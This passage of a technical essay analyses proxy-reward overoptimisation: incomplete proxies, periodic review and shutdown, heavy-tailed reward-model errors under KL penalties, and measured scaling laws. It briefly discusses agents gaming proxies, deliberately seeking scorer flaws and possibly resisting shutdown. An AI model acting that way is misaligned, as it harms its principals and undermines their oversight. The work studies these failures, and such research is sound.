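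Theorem 2 gives two conditions for unlimited harm. When both hold, the agent will eventually reduce the principal's utility to any given level *u* or below, however low *u* is. This is true whichever attributes the proxy covers and whatever route the agent takes.

One condition is *compactness*. For every *u*, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least *u* must form a closed and bounded set, whatever the floors are. Roughly, if the agent changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or has utility below *u*. The other condition is that some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

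The proof uses compactness, which guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among those at least as good as *u*. If the floor allows it, the agent can beat that score by taking more from an unmentioned attribute. The resulting state must then be worse than *u*, because it scores higher than every state at least as good as *u*.

The compactness assumption is necessary here, as a counterexample in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows. Let two attributes satisfy *x* + *y* ≤ 5, let utility be *x* + 2*y*, and let the proxy be *y* alone. Each extra unit of *y* requires giving up one unit of *x* but adds twice as much utility as that unit of *x* provided. The agent can therefore optimise this incomplete proxy forever without harming the principal.

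Compactness usually holds when trade-offs that start out worthwhile eventually stop being so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ),

which is the utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on it. Their Proposition 1 derives compactness from the assumption that each sensitivity declines towards zero as the attribute grows, along with technical conditions on *U* and *C*.

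Another of Neth's examples shows the effect of the floor. Utility is *x* + *y*, the constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20 and the proxy is *x*. The best feasible utility is 6.64. With a floor of 0 on *y*, the agent finishes at *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a utility of 4.25. With a floor of −10, it gives up ten more units of *y* to gain 0.07 of *x*, and utility falls to −5.68. Lowering the floor further reduces utility without limit.

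With the floor at 0, the principal can even end up better off. Neth points out that a principal who starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, ends with a utility of 4.25. The theorem therefore shows that optimisation would be disastrous if the floors were low enough, but whether they are is an empirical question.

The recommender system is a milder case than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest. They present it as an instance of Theorem 2, but the theorem requires a constraint that increases with every attribute, and the constraint in this example squares the attributes, so it increases again below zero. A negative value would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the agent has no reason to push any attribute below zero, however low the floor. When the proxy weights its *J* attributes equally, final utility is 10√*J*, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three. A principal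 who starts with a utility of 16 therefore loses if the proxy includes one or two attributes but gains if it includes three.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If nothing can be worse than −100, the set of feasible states at least that good includes every feasible state, so it extends forever in the direction of less of everything and is not compact. But overoptimisation doesn't depend on whether utility has a lower limit. One can compress the utility *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than which, and the agent will still finish in the same corner.

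Neth proposes replacing compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some unmentioned attribute is currently above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Under this condition, by Theorem 1, an agent that converges leaves the principal worse off than at the start. Actual Balance is easier to interpret than compactness but stricter than necessary. In the recommender example, a state with zero diversity and 5.77 of each other attribute has a utility of 17.3, more than the starting 16. Actual Balance therefore fails for diversity, and by symmetry for well-being. The principal still ends up worse off because both attributes reach zero together. For the result to hold, it is enough that every state with *all* the unmentioned attributes at their floors is worse than the present one.

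### A proxy that covers everything with the wrong weights

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies leave out some attributes, and Neth calls them subset proxies. A principal can also keep every attribute and guess the weights, a case Theorem 2 doesn't cover. For example, if true utility is *αx* + *βy* and nobody knows *α* or *β*, the principal might optimise *x* + *y*.

The difference is large in both examples. If the recommender's proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement three times the weight of diversity and well-being, the agent finishes with a true utility of 17.9, up from 16 at the start. If they are weighted seven to one, the true utility ends at exactly 16, and only a higher ratio leaves the principal worse off than at the start.

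If *y* has no floor in the example with exponential costs, a proxy that ignores *y* leads to unlimited loss. A proxy that weights *x* three times as heavily as *y* gives a utility of 6.23, close to the best possible 6.64, and even a weight of a hundred to one gives 1.97. Any fixed positive weight on *y* limits the loss, because at some point giving up more *y* would lower the agent's score by more than the extra *x* would raise it.

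So the theorem applies to attributes that the proxy leaves out completely, and in these examples a rough weight is far better than none. The loss can still be arbitrarily large if the weights are wrong enough. Cross and colleagues prove that proxies sensitive to every attribute can still be catastrophic, but not that such proxies are likely.

How much this helps depends on why the attribute was missing. Designers who forgot about diversity or thought it too minor to include can add it with a guessed weight, but they can't give well-being any weight if they have no way to measure it. Neth considers subset proxies worth studying for this reason, and I think the theorem still largely applies when an attribute can't be measured.

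### Holding the unmentioned attributes fixed

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is an agent that leaves unchanged every attribute the proxy omits. The principal gives the agent a proxy that is the true utility function with those attributes fixed at their current values. By Proposition 2, this proxy equals true utility in every state the agent can reach. Increasing the proxy therefore always increases true utility, so the agent can act at any speed without overshooting a point where true utility starts to fall.

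But the restriction can make the agent useless. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being at 7 each use 98 of the 100 units of resources. The other two units allow revenue and engagement of 1 each, which is what the site already has, so the agent can't improve anything.

It is also hard to tell an agent to preserve things nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite early research that tries to do this by penalising changes to the world in general, and they expect that doing it reliably will remain difficult.

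### Revising the proxy at intervals

Their other remedy is regular review. At intervals of length *δ*, the principal looks at everything that has happened so far and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off.

This achieves nothing against a worst-case agent. Proposition 3 concerns an agent that raises a proxy attribute at a small rate *ε* while reducing an unmentioned one at the large rate 1/*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1 per day, it would destroy all seven units of diversity in under 17 hours and add 0.07 to revenue. For any review interval, however short, some value of *ε* is small enough to leave the principal worse off by the first review. A principal who wants the best guaranteed result should therefore switch the agent off at once, which guarantees a gain of zero.

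Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a more useful result by assuming that the agent is *efficient*. An efficient agent never moves to a state if another feasible state would score at least as well on the proxy, keep every attribute at least as close to its present value, and keep at least one closer. It may still sacrifice diversity, but only when that allows more revenue or engagement.

Under this assumption, Theorem 3 implies that the principal should mention the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities, provided these are strictly higher than the rest. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient change that raises the proxy then also raises true utility, because it moves resources to where they do more good. At the start of the recommender example, a unit of resources is worth 0.5 in revenue or engagement and 0.07 in diversity or well-being. By day 8 it is worth 0.1 in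 every attribute, so moving resources between them brings no further gain.

By Proposition 4, if the state never changes faster than *ε* (here a speed limit for the whole state), it can move at most *εδ* between reviews spaced *δ* apart. The principal is guaranteed an improvement as long as that distance keeps the state inside the neighbourhood from Theorem 3. An agent that works ten times as fast therefore needs reviews ten times as often to keep the same guarantee.

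The safe interval can also shrink while utility is rising. On the path in the table, utility falls back to its starting level after 12 days. It falls back to its day 4 level 6.8 days after day 4, and to its day 7 level only 1.9 days after day 7. Suppose the principal reviews the site once a week. On day 7 utility has risen from 16 to 19.9, and revenue and engagement still have the highest sensitivities, so a principal who follows Theorem 3 and ignores the speed limit will leave the proxy unchanged. By day 14 utility has fallen to 14.1, whereas daily reviews would have stopped the agent on day 8.

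The guarantee can stop holding long before the system reaches the best state. If three attributes are at 1 and the fourth is at 9.85, utility is 12.85 out of a possible 20, but the top three sensitivities are equal. A principal who can mention only two attributes then has no safe choice, because the agent might raise those two by reducing the third, which is just as valuable, and leave the fourth too high.

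Combining the two remedies solves this. In Proposition 5, the principal mentions only the most and the least sensitive attributes at each review, the agent holds the rest fixed, and the process converges to the best possible state. The recommender reaches that state in two rounds. The first trades diversity for revenue, which brings both to 5 and raises utility from 16 to 18. The second trades well-being for engagement, which also brings both to 5 and raises utility to 20.

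### What the principal has to observe

These remedies require the principal to know every attribute's sensitivity at each review, including the sensitivities of the unmentioned attributes. To calculate these, the principal needs to know how true utility would respond to small changes in each attribute. Neth finds this self-defeating, since people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about.

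That seems right about community well-being, but a principal can lack a complete objective for another reason. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell justify the limit on *J* on the grounds that listing everything one values is too much work. An editor may recognise at a glance that a front page has become monotonous without having thought to write "variety" into the specification. Periodic review suits a principal who can judge a result but couldn't have described it in advance. It helps much less when the principal can't judge the result either.

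Neth also discusses a less demanding policy, which requires the principal to know only whether things are getting better or worse. The principal runs the agent until true utility starts to fall, stops it, and looks for a better proxy. In the recommender example, a daily check would reveal the first fall on day 9, when utility is still 19.9. The policy doesn't guarantee the best state, or even any improvement, since the first change might be for the worse.

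The principal's ability to correct the agent also depends on prompt information. If harm to the community takes five days to become visible, the principal first sees a fall in utility on day 14, two days after the agent has finished. A delay in measurement is therefore as bad as a long gap between reviews. Neth adds that utility may fall for reasons unrelated to the agent, and that an agent might resist being switched off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the agent not interfere with the principal's ability to change its objective.

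### Reviews in experiments

In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) study when to schedule a fixed number of reviews. They assume that the agent's errors grow with the number of steps since the last review, and that each review removes a fixed share of the error in the work it covers. If reviews take no effort, the best schedule spaces them almost evenly. If a longer draft takes more effort to review, the gaps between reviews should start short and then stay the same or grow.

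This is nearly the opposite of the recommender example, in which reviews need to become more frequent towards the peak. The models disagree because Luo and Ding assume that error depends only on the time since the last review, while in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the danger also depends on how close the state is to the point where further trade-offs do harm. The right review schedule for a real project depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

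Luo and Ding tested several schedules on ten web pages, each of which an AI agent built in ten steps:

| Reviews after steps | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 7.74 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 6.58 |

Reviews at any time helped a lot, but bunching them at the start or end helped less. The scores of the two best schedules differed by less than the standard error of either score, about 0.2, so the experiment doesn't show that increasing the gaps between reviews gives better pages than keeping them nearly even. In a second task, writing about previous research for 40 papers, quality was 3.93 without review and between 4.86 and 5.06 with it, whatever the schedule. In both tasks, an AI model played the human reviewer and had the design brief or original text that the agent was supposed to match, so the experiments provide little evidence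 about reviewers who are unsure what they want.

Developers of language models already revise their proxies by collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model, then optimise the language model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds, as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, while the gains from each round got smaller. Restarting each round from the original model was robust but limited how far optimisation could go. Models started in other ways often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

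In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent can move to any feasible state, so damage can be reversed. A principal who returns on day 14 and finds diversity and well-being at zero can restore both by including them in a new proxy. A real community that has lost its members' trust may not recover so easily, in which case the principal has to review the agent's actions before the damage occurs.

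## Selecting on a noisy measure when errors can be extreme

A proxy that covers every aspect of quality can still fail because its scores contain errors. When the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, stronger selection keeps improving true quality, though by less than it raises the score. This result depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

### Light and heavy tails

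The *tail* of a distribution is the probability of a value above some high level *t*. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if its tail eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws, and when it does, it almost never reaches 11. A variable that exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*² has a heavy tail known as a power law. One draw in a hundred exceeds 10, and a quarter of those exceed 20.

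Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. A correct answer has a true value of 1, an incorrect one has 0, and each answer's score is its true value plus an independent error. The table shows what share of the answers above a given score are correct for a standard normal error, an exponential error with mean 1, and an error that exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*² for *t* of at least 1.

| Score above | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
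|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 73% | 50.5% |

With the power law, a correct answer needs an error above 99 to score above 100, which has a probability of 1/9,801. An incorrect answer needs an error above 100, which has a probability of 1/10,000. These probabilities are almost equal, so a principal who keeps only answers above 100, about one in 10,000, does barely better than one who picks at random. With exponential error, a correct answer's extra point always makes a high score *e* times as likely, so the share of kept answers that are correct stays at 73 per cent. With normal error, the advantage of the extra point grows with the threshold.

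The three scorers rank in the opposite order on average accuracy. The scorer with power-law errors rates a correct answer higher than an incorrect one 84 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for exponential errors and 76 per cent for normal ones. A principal who chose a scorer by this test would pick the one that does worst under strong selection.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version when true values have an upper limit and errors are independent. As the number of candidates in best-of-*n* selection grows, the selected candidate's true value approaches the maximum under normal error, levels off under exponential-type error, and returns to the original average under heavy-tailed error.

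Much the same happens if true value has no upper limit but has a light tail. Suppose true value is standard normal and the error still follows a power law. An output can score above 100 because its true value is near 100, which practically never happens, or because its error is near 100, which happens about once in 10,000 outputs. Nearly all scores above 100 therefore come from extreme errors. The average true value of these outputs is about 0.02, whereas it would be about 50 if the error were also standard normal.

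### Weak and strong Goodhart effects

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how the correlation between the goal and the measure changes among the top-scoring candidates as selection becomes stricter. The Goodhart effect is *weak* if the correlation goes to zero, which makes further optimisation of the measure useless, and *strong* if the correlation becomes negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

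Exponential error with a bounded goal produces a weak effect, shown as the plateau in the table. With normal error, the correlation also falls to zero, but very slowly, and the goal keeps rising meanwhile. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) later named this case *benign* in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

In the example above, where the error follows a power law and the goal is bounded, incorrect answers that score above 10 average 20, while correct ones average 19. This is because power-law errors above a given level average a fixed multiple of that level (here, double). A correct answer needs an error of only 9 to pass the threshold, so it tends to overshoot by less. Among the answers that pass, a higher score is therefore weak evidence of a wrong answer.

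Under a strong effect in this sense, the expected goal rises and then falls back towards its original average, so the outcome is no worse than with no selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" for a more severe effect, in which the goal falls to its lowest possible value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a limit on how selective a principal can safely be. If the correlation between goal and measure is *ρ*, the principal should not keep a top share much smaller than √(1/*ρ*² − 1). At a correlation of 0.9, this limit is nearly half of all candidates, and at 0.99 it is 14 per cent. To select the top one per cent safely, the principal would need a correlation of 0.99995.

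These alarming figures come from an example with a bounded goal and power-law error. In another of their examples, the goal also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the error. The rule would put the start of harm at about one candidate in 256, but harm begins only at about one in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1, because extreme scores then come mostly from extremely good candidates.

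### What a KL penalty can prevent

Developers train with a KL penalty to keep the model's outputs close to those on which the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues ask whether this penalty works when the reward *U* is the true value *V* plus an error *X*.

Their Theorem 4 shows that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of *V*, and *V* has no upper limit, the best policy under the KL penalty reaches any desired level of true value once the penalty is weak enough. For a penalty of weight *β*, that policy is a Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the original probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to *e* to the power *U*/*β*. Since *U* is the sum of *V* and *X*, this factor splits into one part for *V* and one for *X*. Because *V* and *X* are independent, the distribution of *V* then shifts exactly as it would if there were no error. For example, if *V* is standard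 normal and the errors are also normal, the new average of *V* is 1/*β* however large the errors are, although the errors do increase the KL divergence.

The theorem needs a stricter condition than Kwa and colleagues state. Their definition counts exponential error as light-tailed. If *V* is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, a best policy exists only when *β* is above 1, so the average of *V* stays below 1. Otherwise, the agent can raise its penalised reward without limit through error alone. The theorem holds if the tails are thinner than every exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues require roughly this in Theorem 6, a similar result about keeping only outputs above a threshold.

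The conclusion reverses if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model. By Theorem 1, for any reward level and any positive limit on KL divergence from that model, there is then a distribution with expected reward above the level and KL divergence below the limit. Theorem 3 extends this to language models, which produce their outputs one token at a time.

The power law shows why. The original model makes an error above one million once in 10¹² outputs. Suppose the new policy does so once in 1,000 outputs and lowers the probability of everything else in proportion. Each of these outputs contributes at least a million, so expected reward rises by at least about 1,000. (The actual figure is about 2,000, because errors above a million average two million.) The divergence is

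KL = 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

Because error is independent of true value, the outputs that became more common are no better than the rest, so the average true value does not change. If true value and error were both standard normal, 0.02 nats could raise the expected score by at most 0.28.

If the policy instead produces errors above one billion once in a million outputs, expected reward rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats. For a given frequency of errors, the expected reward grows in proportion to their size, while the divergence grows only with the logarithm of their size.

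Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose penalising Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence. Order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL divergence is the average of the logarithm, so very large ratios affect the Rényi divergence much more. A policy that makes a rare output a billion times more likely can have a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 13.8 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the expected reward for some heavy tails, such as one that shrinks like *e* to the power −√*t*, but their proof does not cover power laws. In their experiments with heavy-tailed rewards, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the reward better aligned with a reference measure of quality than KL penalties did.

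Best-of-*n* selection is much less exposed to extreme errors, because every candidate comes from the original model. Under the same power law, the largest error among a thousand candidates is typically about 38.

### When the error depends on true value

Every reassuring result so far assumes that error is independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption, and without it even light-tailed errors can do serious damage.

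Suppose that correct and incorrect answers are equally common and that the scores of each are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.25 for incorrect ones. Correct answers then make up 74 per cent of answers scoring above 2, 50 per cent of those above 5, and less than 2 per cent of those above 8. Their share falls because incorrect scores vary more, which outweighs the one-point difference in means when the threshold is high enough.

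Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that best-of-*n* first improves and then deteriorates whenever correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger standard deviation. They put the turning point at roughly

*n* = exp((*μ*₍c₎ − *μ*₍w₎)² / (2(*σ*₍w₎ − *σ*₍c₎)²)),

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. The formula gives about 3,000 candidates here. It is only a rough guide, since the two tails balance at a score that about one answer in 32,000 reaches. Gui and colleagues prove a broader version for normal errors whose spread varies with a bounded true value. Under ever stronger selection, the result approaches whichever true value has the noisiest scores. If the worst answers are the noisiest, best-of-*n* ends up worse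 than a random choice.

An unbiased score does not solve this problem. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is standard normal and the score adds zero-mean normal error only when true value lies between −1 and 1. High scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected outputs tends to 1, because stricter selection favours the best outputs within the noisy range. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give this limit as 0, but their argument still holds because true value stops improving at a mediocre level.

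Majka and El-Mhamdi drop independence in two specific settings. In one, goal and error are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. If *a* is larger than *b*, the expected goal among candidates that score above *m* grows like

*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

while the correlation between goal and measure goes to zero. The effect is therefore benign whatever the covariance. The condition on the variances matters, because it guarantees that *a* + *c*, the covariance between the goal and the measure, is positive. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the goal falls by a quarter of a point for each point added to the threshold. Such a measure points the wrong way from the start, so ordinary testing would probably expose it.

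They summarise this as a result about light tails in general but prove it only for jointly normal variables. In the example with different spreads, each group's scores are normal, but goal and error are not jointly normal, and the effect is far from benign.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other setting, the goal is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and the error follows a power law, with larger errors more likely when the goal is small. As *m* grows, the expected goal among candidates that score above *m* shrinks towards zero, its lowest possible value, like (*η*/*m*)^(*b*−1), where *η* is the smallest possible error and *b* is now a shape parameter. A larger *b* means a lighter tail. They conclude that the expected goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

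That conclusion depends on measuring pressure by the threshold. The share of candidates above *m* also shrinks like (*η*/*m*)^(*b*−1), so the expected goal roughly equals the share the principal keeps. With *η* = 1, the top millionth lies above a score of 1,000 when *b* = 3 and above 100 when *b* = 4, and in both cases its average goal is about a millionth. The loss comes from the link between small goals and large errors, and it is the same in both cases for a principal who selects a fixed share.

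Extreme errors also cause the worst case in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper. In their construction, the goal has no lower limit, and the error's tail gets thicker as the goal's value falls. The error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal, yet strong enough selection on the measure pushes the goal's expected value below any given level.

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the chat model's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but broadly consistent with a light tail.

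Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate very highly. Using the highest-scoring sequence they found one per cent of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, but the sequence was so unlikely under the chat model that the KL divergence would be 13.35 nats. In the heavy-tailed calculation, by contrast, a tiny divergence produced an enormous reward. The search covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it could not rule out extreme errors elsewhere.

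More recently, Yano and colleagues compared reward-model scores with known correctness, using six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance. When that happens, best-of-*n* eventually tends to select incorrect answers as *n* grows, even if the scores are normally distributed.

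Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer. For one reward model, accuracy peaked at two candidates and fell by 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the second candidate on, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these was a 7B Starling model, from the same family as the model whose scores Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed.

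These results also qualify the claim that average accuracy is a poor guide. Gui and colleagues tested how well different statistics predicted where a cap on the number of candidates would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, correctness among the top scores reached 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. In theory, a model can rank well overall and still be inaccurate among its top scores, but in this sample the models that were inaccurate there were mostly bad at ranking too. The spread of the top scores, without information about correctness, reached only 0.355. A developer therefore learns little about the danger from the shape of the score distribution alone.

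Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use "tail" in another sense in *Best-of-Tails*. They estimate the tail for each prompt and select more cautiously when it is heavy. They rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum, so their estimates do not show whether a reward model makes the extreme errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorems.

### Whether training would find the extreme errors

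The heavy-tail theorems prove that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training reaches them. In the calculation above, the original model makes an error above one million once in 10¹² outputs, so a billion samples would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. Training might still reach a bad policy in steps if moderate errors lead to larger ones, and an agent that understood the scorer could deliberately look for flaws in it.

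Kwa and colleagues accept that low-KL policies are only one way to get a high reward. When errors are heavy-tailed, the penalised reward has no maximum, and some of the ways an agent can raise it without limit also improve true value. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together. They worry more about developers adjusting the penalty to hold KL divergence near a fixed target. A fixed divergence limits how much a light-tailed true value can improve but not how much reward can come from errors, so the agent gains more by increasing the errors in its reward than by improving its answers. Kwa and colleagues think true value would then probably end up near its original level, though they have not proved it.

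A limit on the reward removes the unlimited gains. Every language model technically has such a limit already, since it can process only finitely many inputs, but a limit in the millions offers little protection. A lower limit can create new problems. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would stop distinguishing between a large loss and a ruinous one.

Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-*n* depends only on the order of the candidates. Compressing the scores therefore doesn't change which answers it picks, as long as a higher original score still gives a higher new one. The same compression can change the outcome of KL-penalised training, because it can turn a heavy-tailed reward into a light-tailed one.

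## Measured effects of optimising language models against a learned reward

The theorems on omitted attributes and extreme errors show that true quality can fall under optimisation pressure, but not how much pressure can be applied to a real language model before it does. Measuring this with people is expensive because they have to judge many answers at every level of pressure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a second model to judge the answers instead.

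### A gold model as the judge

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to define true quality. They sampled pairs of answers from a language model and labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, kept a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy, by best-of-*n* selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation did not use.

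The gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, whose average gold score they set to zero. The curves they fitted to the gold score were

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*,

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

A higher *α* means a faster initial gain, and a higher *β* means the gain erodes sooner. Gao and colleagues found these forms by experiment rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-*n* form after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning form probably fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

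Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | *α*/(2*β*) | *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | *α*²/(4*β*) | *β* × *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) |
| Share of the peak gain at half that distance | 75% | 85% |
| Share of the peak gain at twice that distance | 0% | 61% |

For example, if *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Reaching it takes about 1,400 candidates and gains 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. The last two rows of the table hold for any positive coefficients. On both curves, stopping at half the optimal distance loses less than going twice as far as the optimum. Best-of-*n* rarely gets far past its peak in practice, because doubling the distance quadruples the KL divergence, which in this example would take about 200 billion candidates.

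### What moves the peak

Larger proxies raised the peak gain. For reinforcement learning, *α* was about the same at every proxy size, while *β* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak gain depends exponentially on *α*/*β*, so a small reduction in *β* can raise it substantially. With *α* = 1, reducing *β* from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. The coefficients varied less regularly with the number of labels than with proxy size.

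Of the two language models optimised, the one with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that more capable agents exploit a flawed measure faster, although it compared only two sizes.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

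They also used the reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy *k* times. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each round repeats the first part of the curve, so the peak is *k* times as far away and *k* times as high. This cannot continue indefinitely, and in the later experiments with repeated retraining, the gains shrank with each round.

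The main limitation of the design is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. It measures the error a proxy makes in learning from labels, but not the difference between the labels and what people want. A proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would show no overoptimisation by this measure, even if the gold model gave flattery high scores.

### The same hump without a reward model

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL penalty. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the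 one in the dataset.

The win rate again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under the looser penalties, models often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls with *d*, but they aren't enough to determine its exact formula.

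The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result on model size, because in these methods the language model is also the reward model, so a larger language model means a larger reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, accuracy at predicting preferences was not clearly related to the quality of the summaries, so a developer could not have used that accuracy to decide when to stop training.

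### How much pressure a set of labels supports

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a simple model to derive a rule for how far to optimise with a given number of labels, which neither experiment produced.

Each response in a large pool has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and each suits a given prompt with probability *p*. The developer has *M* comparisons between pairs of responses and chose the pairs without knowing their rewards. Given the comparisons and the list of suitable responses, a policy picks one of those responses, staying within *K* nats of a base policy that does not depend on the rewards. The policy's gain is its average true reward minus the base policy's.

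*K* limits the gain first. A policy that stays within *K* nats can do little better than concentrate on the best *e*^(−*K*) of the base policy's responses, and the average of that slice of a normal distribution is at most *σ*√(2*K*). The data impose a second limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. The policy has no information about the rest, so it cannot expect to beat the best of those 2*pM*. Together,

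gain ≤ *σ*√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can achieve gains of this general form. They take about √(2*M*) responses and compare every pair to rank them. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response from a random subset of those that suit the prompt. Its gain is at least a constant times *σ*√min{*K*, ln(*p*√(2*M*))}. Random errors in the labels change only the constant.

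They conclude that *K* should grow like ln(*pM*). For best-of-*n*, where *K* is about ln *n* − 1, the number of candidates should therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Suppose that *σ* = 1, one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, and the developer has 100,000 comparisons. The data limit is ln 2,001, or 7.6 nats, which is reached with about 5,400 candidates, and the gain is at most 3.9. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 9.9 nats and the maximum gain by 14 per cent, to 4.45. If the developer can generate only 150 candidates, *K* is about 4 nats and the maximum gain is 2.83 with either dataset.

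At these values, however, the two bounds are far apart. The policy that Aouad and colleagues construct would rank 447 responses, of which four or five suit the prompt. Its gain is about 1, and going beyond 1.5 nats, or about 11 candidates, adds little. The factor of √2 that they report between their bounds holds only when *p* stays fixed and *M* is extremely large. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether this developer should draw a dozen candidates or several thousand.

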